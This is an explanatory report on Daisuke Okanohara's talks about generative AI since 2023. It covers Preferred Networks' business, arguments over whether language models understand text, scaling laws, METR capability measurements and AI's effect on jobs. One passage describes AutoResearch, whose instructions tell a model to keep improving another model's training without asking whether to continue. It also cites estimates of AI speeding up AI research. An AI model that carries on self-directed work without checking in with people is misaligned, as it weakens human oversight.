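# Daisuke Okanohara's talks and interviews on generative AI since 2023

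## Who Okanohara is and what the public record contains

Daisuke Okanohara (岡野原大輔) is a Japanese computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Preferred Networks (PFN), a Tokyo company that makes AI chips, computing services, language models and applications. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has explained generative AI to statisticians, game developers, language researchers, trade-fair visitors, reporters and officials of two ministries. Most of the talks are in Japanese, and slides for most of them are available on his website or a ministry's.

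In his talks, Okanohara keeps returning to whether a language model understands what it writes, how fast such models improve, what they will do to jobs and industries, and why Japan should build its own when it can rent American models and download Chinese ones for free. PFN, the company he founded, earns money or hopes to from the answers he gives, so this section introduces both.

### From a student search engine to chief executive

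As a student, Okanohara won a place three times in Mitou Youth, a public programme that funds young engineers. His last Mitou project grew into the search business of Preferred Infrastructure, as he recalls in *Daisuke Okanohara, Co-founder and President & CEO, Preferred Networks, Inc*, an interview with the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun. He founded Preferred Infrastructure in 2006 with Toru Nishikawa and others while still a graduate student, and received a doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2010. Between those years he interned for a month or two at Google's American headquarters, and he copied Google's way of developing products when he returned.

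Okanohara and Nishikawa turned to AI in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, recognised images far better than earlier programs. They decided to work entirely on this technique. They split off the search business and in March 2014 founded PFN to apply AI to factories, vehicles, robots and materials.

When the talks on generative AI began in 2023, Okanohara was a representative director of PFN and its head of research. PFN gave his English title as "Chief Executive Researcher", while Matlantis' *Daisuke Okanohara*, a profile by the subsidiary he also runs, has "Chief Research Officer", which is closer to the Japanese. On 28 February 2025 he became chief technology officer as well, according to Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Change* (2025). On 26 November 2025 he took over from Nishikawa as chief executive, and Nishikawa became chairman. In his comment in Preferred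 Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2025), Okanohara put measurable results in industry and society first among his priorities, ahead of building a strong team and leading the worldwide development of AI. The change matters for reading the talks because the speaker, previously PFN's chief researcher, is now responsible for its sales and funding.

### What PFN sells

PFN works at four levels, which Okanohara usually draws as a stack: chips at the bottom, then computing services, AI models, and finished products. The most recent full description is in his slides for the finance ministry's research institute, *生成AIの進化と未来* ("The evolution and future of generative AI"; Okanohara, 2026).

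PFN started developing its chips, the MN-Core series, in 2016, began using the first generation in-house in 2020 and has sold the second to outside customers since 2024. In 2027 it plans to offer the L1000, a chip for running language models with memory stacked directly on the part that calculates. Okanohara promises ten times the performance per yen of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip most AI runs on today. That figure is a forecast, but there is outside evidence of the older chips' energy efficiency. MN-3, a PFN supercomputer with MN-Core processors, topped the Green500 ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers three times. PFN also rents out computing power as a cloud service.

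PFN's models include PLaMo, a family of language models it trained from scratch in Japan, and a model that calculates the energy of arrangements of atoms. The second powers Matlantis, a simulator for finding new materials, which PFN launched in 2021 with the oil company ENEOS. Nearly 80 companies and institutions used Matlantis in the spring of 2024, and more than 150 did two years later. PFN's other products include Kachaka, a small transport robot, and MiseMise, which analyses camera footage of supermarket shelves. PFN's corporate factbook puts its staff at about 350 (Preferred Networks, 2024), a very small number for four lines of business.

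In *Co-Founders' Message*, Nishikawa and Okanohara defend PFN's decision to work on chips, models and applications together. They argue that building models and applications shows them what future chips will have to do, and that knowing how chips will develop helps them decide what to build on top. The argument is reasonable, but the strategy is expensive. Toyota invested 1 billion yen in 2015 and another 10.5 billion in 2017. Okanohara told CNBC, in an interview that NBC San Diego also carried, that PFN would need "huge funds" when it brought its hardware to the world market. He expected the company to list on the stock market at that point, about three to five years after the interview.

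In *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO as Japan's AI chip ambitions outgrow private funding* (September 2026), Hsiao attributed the company's funding pressure to the cost of manufacturing chips in volume, which now exceeds the cost of designing them. A week later, Preferred Networks (PFN) announced a capital alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026). Mitsubishi Heavy agreed to invest 10 billion yen, subject to a vote of PFN's shareholders, and the two companies will develop AI for infrastructure and national security.

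### The talks and interviews in order

The first talk, on 25 May 2023, was an academic lecture at a symposium on statistical mathematics. In *生成モデルは世界をどのように理解しているのか* ("How do generative models understand the world?"), Okanohara (2023) asked why a model that learns only to generate data also acquires other knowledge, and why it can handle tasks unlike those in its training. No PFN product appears in the talk, and the only advertisement is a slide of Okanohara's own books, including two published by Iwanami that year. *大規模言語モデルは新たな知能か* ("Are large language models a new intelligence?") is for general readers. *拡散モデル* ("Diffusion models"), which later won the Okawa Publication Prize, explains the mathematics behind image generators for specialists.

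Three months later, on 23 August, Okanohara spoke at CEDEC, Japan's conference for game developers. His talk, *AIはゲームをどのように変えるのか* ("How will AI change games?"; Okanohara, 2023), reused much of the May lecture and added material on three-dimensional scenes and game characters with memories. This time he also presented PFN's products, labelling seven of the slides "PR", including those for a 3D scanning service and for Omega Crafter, a survival game. He also mentioned his column on AI in the magazine *Nikkei Robotics*, which has run monthly since 2015.

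Okanohara gave five talks between February and May 2024. On 2 February he addressed an education ministry panel on university research into next-generation semiconductors. The ministry's file name carries the date 19 March, so the slides may be listed under either month. In *未来社会での先端半導体の活用領域* ("Uses of advanced semiconductors in the society of the future"), Okanohara (2024) added to his self-introduction a seat on the panel for Japan's AI guidelines for business, which he was helping to write while running research at a company.

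On 15 March he spoke to language researchers at NLP2024, in a workshop on the roles of industry, universities and government. *大規模言語モデル開発の展望と今後の課題* ("Prospects and challenges in developing large language models") (Okanohara, 2024) is the most technical of the 2024 decks, with pages on training data, model design and the cost of running models. It ends with a call for companies and universities to share datasets and problems, and invitations to two open days at PFN, one of which, for students, was already full. *I Participated Online in Generative AI Conference 2024* (Shigeoka, 2024), posted on 8 May, lists a half-hour slot for Okanohara on the frontier and prospects of language models, near the start of that conference.

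Okanohara spoke to the education ministry again on 14 May, this time to a panel choosing priorities for research in information science. His presentation, *今後の生成AIに必要な研究開発* ("Research and development needed for generative AI"; Okanohara, 2024), repeated the February recommendations almost word for word. He asked the ministry to give researchers access to the best computers and AI models, support the use of AI in science, and let more people move back and forth between companies and universities. In both decks, he added under the first recommendation that PFN could help build and maintain the models, so the advice, though sensible enough, would also create a customer for PFN.

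Ten days later, on 24 May, Okanohara spoke to a business audience at AI EXPO, a trade fair. The talk was partly meant to sell, and twelve of the 34 slides in *生成AIの進化と今後の展望* ("The evolution of generative AI and its outlook") (Okanohara, 2024) cover PFN's own models and services. One of them shows the layers of the generative AI business, with an offer to work with partners at any layer.

Okanohara gave the CNBC interview alongside Nishikawa in 2025, probably early in the year, because he still has the title of chief executive researcher in it and the sudden fame of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, is recent news. The interview was meant to present PFN to foreign viewers and, as the talk of a listing suggests, to foreign investors. The student newspaper's interview, on a page dated 1 April 2026, covers his career and includes advice for students. In it he compares the future of AI with electricity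 and water.

On 24 April 2026 he spoke at the finance ministry's research institute, by then as chief executive, in a talk whose subtitle mentioned domestic AI and physical AI (AI that acts in the material world, as in robots). The deck has 53 slides, including a seven-slide section on PFN's work, and is the fullest statement of the case for Japanese models. In a one-paragraph comment for the Mitsubishi Heavy alliance on 16 September 2026, he said that AI for critical systems needs not only better models but also reliability, fast response and continuous operation, with hardware and software designed together. PFN's website also has a blog series under his name, "Okanohara Daisuke's Lunchtime Talk".

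### How far to trust slides

Slides are good evidence of wording, numbers and dates. In four decks from the first half of 2024, Okanohara announced a PFN model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) for around that autumn, so readers can check whether it came out without relying on a listener's memory. He also reuses slides, which makes small edits easy to see. In May 2023 he wrote that predicting text well and understanding it do not coincide completely, but largely do. In the August version he kept only the statement that they largely coincide.

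That edit may not mean much, since he could have spoken the missing half aloud, or cut it because game developers had less use for it. When space on a slide is short, speakers tend to cut qualifications first, and they sometimes leave out whole subjects. At NLP2024 he noted on a slide that there were other problems in developing language models, and that he had narrowed the list for lack of time. Some slides held only a video demonstration, and little remains of those beyond a link.

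Figures from other people need similar care. At AI EXPO, Okanohara showed an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI would add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030. We can infer that he thought the number worth showing, but not that he would defend it. He sometimes writes down his doubts. When he broke down where the money spent on AI services goes for the finance ministry's institute, he added that the estimates were quite likely to be far off. Where he gives a figure without such a caveat, he may have been surer of it, or he may just not have had room for one on the slide.

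Interviews have the opposite weakness. They contain whole sentences, but a journalist chose them and often someone else translated them. The English text of the student newspaper interview is the worst example. It reads like machine translation, and its stated publication date, 13 November 2026, is seven months after the date of the page. In it Okanohara also says that computers get 1.5 times faster every year and would therefore be hundreds of millions of times faster in ten or twenty years, but growth at that rate gives a factor of about 58 after ten years and about 3,300 after twenty. The error could be Okanohara's, the student reporter's or the translator's. The interview is usable for the outline of his career but is a poor source for any number.

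### The basic terms

A language model assigns a probability to a piece of text. At CEDEC Okanohara used a Japanese sentence meaning "I run every morning", which gets a high probability, and the same words in a jumbled order, which get a low one. The model works from left to right. It estimates how likely the first word is, then the second given the first, then the third given the first two, and multiplies the results:

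p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A program that can do this can also write by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text, which is how ChatGPT produces an answer. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, usually with billions of parameters, trained on a very large amount of text to do the same job.

In a footnote to the May 2023 lecture, Okanohara explains that current models use tokens rather than words as the units in the formula. Tokens are chunks of text that an algorithm determines automatically, and each may be a whole word or part of one. Tokens can also come from other data, such as images. In one of the CEDEC slides, the question "What is this photo?" becomes five text tokens, the photo becomes a series of numbered image tokens, and the model replies with two more tokens, "giraffe" and "it is". Companies also charge for AI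 by the token, which is why Okanohara later used the word in talks about electricity and trade.

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of making such a model. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in existing text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its parameters to predict better. The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. PLaMo-13B, which PFN released in September 2023, has 13 billion parameters, which was small even then by the standards of the leading laboratories. By Okanohara's account, PFN trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of Japanese and English, using 480 GPUs of a public supercomputer for a little under a month.

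After pre-training, developers usually train the model further on smaller collections of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. A foundation model is pre-trained once, at high cost, and then used for many different tasks. A company that wants to translate documents and sort customer complaints can now describe both jobs to the same model in ordinary language, instead of building a separate system for each.

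## What language models understand and how fast they improve

### Why predicting words should require understanding

Okanohara's main argument about language models has barely changed since May 2023. He holds that a model which predicts the next word well must understand the text, because many next words are impossible to guess otherwise. The formula behind this is the one from the previous section, in a shorter form:

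p(w₁…wₙ) = Π p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

Π stands for repeated multiplication. The formula has no term for meaning, so Okanohara used much of the May 2023 lecture to explain how a model could still learn it.

His example was the sentence "For these reasons, I went with my father to ___ and asked for advice." To fill the gap, a reader would want to know who the two people are, what the reasons were, and where people take that kind of problem. He thinks a model learns roughly in order of difficulty, first the meanings of words, then phrases and sentences, then the situation behind them. The guess itself isn't needed, but the model gains useful abilities as a side effect of practicing such guesses.

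For the finance ministry's institute in April 2026, Okanohara used a detective novel as his example instead of the father. He argued that if an AI can read the whole book and then complete the sentence "I've got it! The culprit is …", it has understood the novel and worked out the solution. He flatly rejected the charge that models only parrot their training text. He borrowed the example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had used it earlier according to *predicting the next word leads to real understanding*, a page of notes on the website Scrapbox.

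The novel is the better example, because a good mystery has a right answer that the phrasing doesn't reveal. The example's weakness is that training rewards finding that answer only very slightly. Training minimises the average error over all words, and the error on each word (its "loss") is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a model splits its probability equally between ten suspects, its loss on the culprit's name is ln 10, or about 2.3. In a novel of 100,000 words, solving the crime would therefore lower the average loss by only about 0.00002, so a model can have an excellent average and still name the wrong person.

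Murata, a researcher at Tottori University, tried something close to the detective test in *ChatGPTを用いた小説関連研究* ("Research on fiction using ChatGPT"). Murata had ChatGPT write synopses of detective stories, then gave them back to ChatGPT and asked who did it. Murata, who used the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, notes that ChatGPT was weak at logic. This test is less strict than Okanohara's because ChatGPT also invented the crimes.

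### Learning from cases and from rules

At AI EXPO in May 2024, Okanohara added a second argument, about how language models learn. Older machine learning is inductive, extracting rules from many individual cases. People also learn deductively, by reading a rule in a textbook and applying it to cases. Text contains both cases and rules, so a language model's training data includes thousands of descriptions of people catching colds as well as medical textbooks that explain why they do. Okanohara concluded that AI was starting to understand the real world and "common sense", and he was still using a version of the slide in 2026.

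In the same AI EXPO deck, Okanohara gave a good reason for caution. Citing research by Allen-Zhu, he explained that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but only if its training data states each fact at least 100 times, and ideally 1,000, in different wordings. A person can learn that PFN's head office is in Otemachi by reading it once, but a model needs the sentence rephrased a hundred times to learn it efficiently. So in training, a model learns even a stated rule rather like a collection of cases.

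Models do much better when the prompt includes rules. In 2023 Okanohara explained this ability, called in-context learning, with research suggesting that the layers of a Transformer (the standard design for language models) can imitate steps of training as the model processes the prompt. The model adapts to the instructions and examples it is given, while its parameters stay fixed. Okanohara used this to answer the lecture's other question, why models can handle tasks unlike those in their training.

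### Can a model predict without understanding?

Okanohara granted part of this objection in May 2023, in the qualification that he later left off the slide. He also said that day that a model can't understand what its training signal doesn't supply. He doubted that the existing framework could fix the underlying cause of hallucination, the invention of false facts, although connecting chatbots to outside services would solve much of the problem in practice.

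Niimi, of Meijo University, takes a more skeptical view in *大規模言語モデルの構造的問題としてのハルシネーションの不可避性についての一考察* ("On the inevitability of hallucination as a structural problem of large language models"). One of the experiments changed the roles in the prompt, and another had a model produce bibliographic details of papers. Niimi sorted the causes of the false answers into two patterns and concluded that models learn grammatical dependencies between tokens, and that knowledge is embedded only as a by-product. Okanohara also calls knowledge a by-product of prediction, so the two largely agree on the mechanism. They disagree about how much it can achieve. Invented references are strong evidence that a model's memory is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it understands nothing, since people misremember references to papers they understand.

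The linguist Yuan sides with Okanohara, arguing in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* (2025) ("What exactly did ChatGPT and other large language models get right?") that models reconstruct an approximate picture of the world from descriptions. Yuan rejects the comparison with the "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following rules for symbols. Yuan prefers Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only by its shadows. Sentences with "table" contain information about what people do with tables, and sentences with "hungry" contain information about what hunger makes people do. Okanohara made a related point at CEDEC in 2023, saying that models grasp space and time to some extent despite having no body.

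A different objection came up in an email debate between Okanohara, Takigawa and Orita (2024), printed in the science magazine *Kagaku*. Orita asked whether language models could explain how humans acquire language. Takigawa answered that machine learning provides prediction, not explanation or understanding. Its models are built to fit the observations, so reproducing the data doesn't confirm them as scientific theories. Takigawa is right, but this objection concerns whether models help people understand language, not whether the models themselves understand it. A model could understand a detective novel without helping linguists explain how a child learns to read one.

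### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

In 2023 Okanohara's account of progress rested on scaling laws. When researchers increase the computation C used in training, the loss L falls along a power law, which in its simplest form is

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants found by experiment. Every tenfold increase in computation then lowers the loss by the same percentage. If b is 0.05, for example, that is about 11%. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the size of the model. A company can therefore estimate what a large training run will achieve before paying for it.

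The scaling laws predict a model's loss rather than the skills customers pay for. Okanohara also presented "emergence", the sudden appearance of abilities such as logical reasoning as models grow. In May 2023 he noted that researchers disputed whether the jumps were real, and cited a paper in which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute many of them to the way tests are scored. A score can jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. If an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time will succeed on about 11% of the questions, and one that gets 95% right will succeed on about 60%. In his slides for game developers and trade-fair visitors, Okanohara presented emergence without mentioning the dispute.

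### Small gains and better data in 2024

By May 2024, Okanohara described progress as small improvements adding up, with no big jump. He told the AI EXPO audience that better data and new designs had made it possible to match GPT-4 with a tenth of the model size and computation. One such design is the mixture of experts, which splits parts of the network into blocks and activates only a few of them for each token.

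Okanohara expected the most improvement to come from data. Judging text is easier than writing it, so a model can filter and label training material for a successor stronger than itself. Models can also write new material, and he expected hundreds of times as many "textbooks" as people have written. He had been more careful at NLP2024 two months earlier, where he warned that generated data makes knowledge easier to learn without adding any. The idea that progress would come mostly from data was welcome for a company of PFN's size. On his closing slide at AI EXPO, he concluded that Japanese companies would have a chance because the race wasn't only about scale.

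Sources disagree on whether the gains are many and small. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes the vast majority of the apparent efficiency gains in pre-training to a handful of changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* names two of them, the switch to the Transformer in 2017–2018 and the 2022 correction of how to balance model size against data. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many separate gains in recent open models, including about a factor of two from one training method alone and further gains from using language models to rephrase training text. The Transformer switch and the 2022 correction came before Okanohara's talk, so his description of the most recent year could still be right.

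A few months later, in mid-to-late 2024, the pace of frontier progress roughly doubled on a general index of capabilities, as the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out on a running page of notes. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025. Progress was roughly steady before and after each acceleration, but "no great discontinuity" described the period as a whole poorly.

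### What took over from pre-training

In his April 2026 slides, which reflect that change, Okanohara wrote that improvement from scaling up pre-training was levelling off at the present scale. He quoted Sutskever's comparison of internet text to fossil fuel, which is also limited, since there is only one internet. AI-generated data and reinforcement learning had taken over as sources of improvement. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training reinforces what succeeds. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Okanohara added that the resulting skill carries over to other kinds of problem, and that this stage already uses about as much computation as pre-training and will probably use more.

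Figures released in December 2026 support the second half of this account better than the first. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pre-training loss over time in reply to a similar release by OpenAI. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper in Okanohara's slides. Loss is still falling at both companies, so pre-training has not stopped improving. But Kaplan also wrote that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, tabulated how large those are for some OpenAI models:

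| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o and is more capable, as Okanohara's argument about prediction would suggest. The reasoning models o1 and o3 are also far more capable than GPT-4o, though they predict text about as well as it does. Prediction does seem to build general ability, but by 2026 a large part of what people call a model's intelligence came from something other than prediction.

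Anthropic's figures on computation also support this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest models may have used more. Kaplan also credited algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but called computation perhaps the most important resource for research.

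### AutoResearch

One of Okanohara's examples in April 2026 was AutoResearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model improves the training of another language model. Under its instructions, which are in ordinary language, the model must keep working until someone stops it, and once the experiments have started it must not ask whether to continue, because the human may be asleep. Okanohara told the ministry's institute that a world was coming in which models improve their own training overnight.

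Two years earlier he had advised the education ministry that it was more realistic for AI to support researchers than to do research itself. His change of mind looks justified, although the best outside evidence is hard to inspect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied the question inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

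However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause, that Anthropic got the one-time boost from reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. AutoResearch has a number to improve, but choosing what to study is harder to score, and the advice of 2024 still holds up fairly well for that choice.

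### The forecasts of 2024

**Model size.** At NLP2024 Okanohara said that models had levelled off at 1 to 2 trillion parameters and might still reach about 10 trillion. He reasoned that very large models take so long to train and test that their developers learn too slowly. The leading companies keep their parameter counts secret, and his figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 was itself an estimate. Anthropic's disclosure about computation doesn't settle whether his forecast is right, because a mixture-of-experts model can have many parameters and use few of them at a time.

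In May 2024 Okanohara said it wouldn't be strange if models at GPT-4's level ran on phones within a year. A phone-sized model might match GPT-4 in conversation or reasoning, but by his own numbers it would have to look up much of the knowledge GPT-4 stores. On his slide, GPT-4 scored about 87% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, while Phi-3 mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored about 69%. At two bits per parameter, a model the size of Phi-3 mini can hold a little under one gigabyte of knowledge, and GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion parameters, could hold about 450 gigabytes.

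**Computing power for training.** He also showed a chart in which the computation needed for the newest models outgrew the world's top supercomputers by 2026, possibly leaving no machine able to train them. This didn't happen, because companies built new machines on a scale that the supercomputer trend didn't capture, and better algorithms limited the computation needed. A run of 10²⁶ operations over half a year, the training time his chart assumed, needs about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the 40% efficiency that PFN reached with PLaMo-13B, this takes around 16,000 GPUs that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, far fewer than the million GPUs that his 2026 slides equate with a one-gigawatt data centre. Okanohara had partly anticipated this growth, since his version for the education ministry mentioned machines with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

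Okanohara's fourth forecast was that scaling up the training methods of the time would not be enough for models to learn to represent what other people think and feel. The forecast is almost impossible to check now. Developers have changed the methods as well as the scale, so even a model that represented both perfectly would not refute it.

He also told the education ministry in May 2024 that AI could realistically pass nine Japanese professional examinations within three years, including those for doctors, lawyers and patent attorneys. He warned then that passing an examination is a long way from doing the job. In April 2026 he reported passing-level results for two of the nine, medicine and accountancy, and for the University of Tokyo's entrance examination.

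### The figures of April 2026

Okanohara told the finance ministry's institute that the length of task a language model can handle doubles every four months. His example was Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 12 hours. This measure is METR's "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR finds it by timing people on a set of tasks and testing models on the same set.

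The estimated pace has risen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original estimate of the doubling time, about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR put it at about 3.6 months. Okanohara's figure of four months was therefore slightly cautious, since it implies eightfold growth a year, while 3.6 months implies tenfold. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but the slowdown had not happened by November.

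The horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January version and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, and that the person used for comparison is more like a new hire than an experienced colleague. On his slide, Okanohara made the broader claim that anything with a measurable final result was becoming possible.

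He also claimed that any benchmark is nearly saturated a year after someone creates it. METR's tests fit this claim well. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already shows models close to the limit of the expanded set. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions that Okanohara used as his example of extreme difficulty, fits less well. One question involves translating a Roman-era inscription in Palmyrene script. His slide gave the best score as 21%, an already old result from OpenAI's mid-2025 model o3-pro. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools. The gain is large, but about a quarter of the exam was still unsolved nearly two years after its release in January 2025.

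Okanohara's boldest figure is for the cost of a given level of intelligence, which he said falls to between a hundredth and a thousandth each year. His example, a job that costs 10,000 yen now and would cost 10 yen next year, uses the fast end of that range. Even at the slow end, the cost would halve about every eight weeks. Yu (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, reports that in Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 at high effort scored about the same as Opus 5.5 at its highest effort, at nearly half the cost per task. This single step between two models from one company is compatible with a steep trend, but it can't establish even a hundredfold yearly fall.

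Prices fall much more slowly for customers who always want the best model. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the new price as 40 dollars per million output tokens, down from 50 for the previous version. Okanohara had said in April that token prices ranged from 0.1 to 25 dollars per million.

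## What AI changes in work and industry

### Game characters with memories

Games were the first industry Okanohara discussed in detail. At CEDEC in August 2023, he told developers that language models could give characters a kind of memory that games had never had. A character could remember a fight or a conversation with the player and act on it later.

For short-term memory, a developer can put a compressed account of the character's past into the prompt, which the model reads each time it answers. Long-term memory is stored in the model's parameters. The developer either includes the memories in the original training data or trains the model a little further, called fine-tuning, and saves the result as a small set of extra parameters. Personality and values come from alignment training, the same process that makes chatbots polite. The model first imitates example answers, then learns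 from feedback on its own answers. Okanohara warned that hallucination is always a problem, so a character may thank the player for help in a battle that never took place.

He illustrated this with two research projects. In Generative Agents, language models controlled the inhabitants of a small simulated town, who invited each other to a Valentine's Day party. Okanohara presented the party as spontaneous, although the researchers had given one character the idea. In Voyager, a language model played Minecraft and saved each skill it learned as a short program, such as one that gathers materials, combines them in the right order and fetches more if any are missing. PFN was already using a language model to shape the characters in its own product, MEMES.

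Nine months later, at AI EXPO, Okanohara presented similar techniques as advice for businesses. He said a company can give a model its private data by fine-tuning the model, having it look up documents when a question comes in, or putting whole manuals into a very long prompt. He mentioned reports that models hallucinate more after learning new facts through fine-tuning. A company can't tolerate invented contract terms the way players can tolerate a game character who misremembers a battle, so it has more reason to choose one of the other two methods.

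### Half of all jobs and 15.7 trillion dollars

At the same trade fair, Okanohara made much broader claims about work, saying that AI would affect a great many industries and occupations, without exception, and overturn the structure of whole industries. It would also affect highly educated people, including programmers, researchers, lawyers and managers. He said AI can talk to tens of millions of people at once and write tens of thousands of reports in minutes, and he imagined millions of AIs negotiating contracts with each other in an instant. He predicted that AI would automate 50% of present jobs, that hundreds of millions of people would change their job or industry, and that the economic effect would reach 15.7 trillion dollars by 2030. Opening up new fields would still fall to people, he added, while AI was better at handling existing knowledge.

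He footnoted both numbers. The source for the 50% is a page on the American job site Zippia, Kolmar (2023), *23+ Artificial Intelligence And Job Loss Statistics*, which collects figures from other publications. Kolmar never writes that AI will automate half of all jobs. The nearest figure is that 47% of American employment is at risk of computerisation over the next 20 years. That figure comes from a 2013 Oxford study by Frey and Osborne, who estimated which occupations machines could take over, not how many employers would replace people. Kolmar also gives a range of 9% to 47%, depending on the method, and writes that less than 5% of occupations could be fully automated.

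The page also contradicts the slide that cites it. Kolmar lists software developers among twelve jobs that AI is unlikely to replace, and doctors among those it probably will. Okanohara rightly included programmers in his list of affected occupations, so the page is an odd source for him to cite. The 50% figure deserves no weight. His "hundreds of millions" of people changing jobs is closer to Kolmar's report that up to 375 million people may have to change occupation.

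Okanohara's figure of 15.7 trillion dollars comes from PwC's study *Sizing the prize*, though he left out the words "up to". PwC estimated that AI could add up to that amount to world output in 2030, at 2016 prices. Higher productivity would account for 6.6 trillion, and consumers buying better and more personalised products would account for 9.1 trillion.

*The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains PwC's method. The firm's economists projected world output of 114 trillion dollars in 2030 without new AI and estimated that AI could raise this by up to 14%. If adoption took ten years longer, the gain in 2030 would be 11.2 trillion dollars. They held everything else equal, so a financial crisis could cancel out the whole gain without proving them wrong. PwC published the estimate in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so it isn't a forecast of what generative AI will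 do.

PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) gives a newer estimate for 2035 and warns that the gain is not guaranteed. Cyprus Mail's *AI could boost global GDP by 15 per cent by 2035* (2025) reports that the gain shrinks to 8% or even 1% in the less favourable scenarios. PwC's most pessimistic case in 2018 was nearly 10%.

### Jobs so far

In a Japanese forecast similar to the 50% one, the Nomura Research Institute, working with Osborne, estimated in 2015 that technology could replace about 49% of the country's workforce within 10 to 20 years. Noishi (2026), in *令和8年版「労働経済の分析」（労働経済白書）を読む* ("Reading the 2026 white paper on the labour economy"), summarises the labour ministry's finding that, ten years on, nothing like this has happened. The number of people in work rose by 0.5% between 2022 and 2025, and in many occupations AI does part of the job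 alongside a person. However, the forecast period runs until 2035, the ministry's data stop at December 2025, and most of the research it reviewed covers chatbots rather than agents.

American data show a clearer effect on the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed the payroll records of millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. It narrows when the economists control for education, and part of the divergence began before generative AI, so they call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

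Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in the national household survey. Graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking. Both results can be true, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes another one is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed.

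Okanohara was right that AI would reach educated work, and it seems to be reaching beginners first. There is less evidence that people move on to new fields. In a survey Noishi cites from the white paper, 23.5% of respondents said the time saved by automation of all kinds went mainly into more valuable work, such as planning and improvement. Another 19.1% said it went into covering for missing staff.

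### How to manage an agent

By April 2026 Okanohara was giving more practical advice, ending a talk at the finance ministry's institute with a page on how people should work with agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps and use other software. Okanohara advised people to set the goal and the limits. If they can express both as numbers and score the result, AI can do the optimising by itself. Giving AI a large job whole rarely works, so someone has to split it into tasks and decide which to give to AI.

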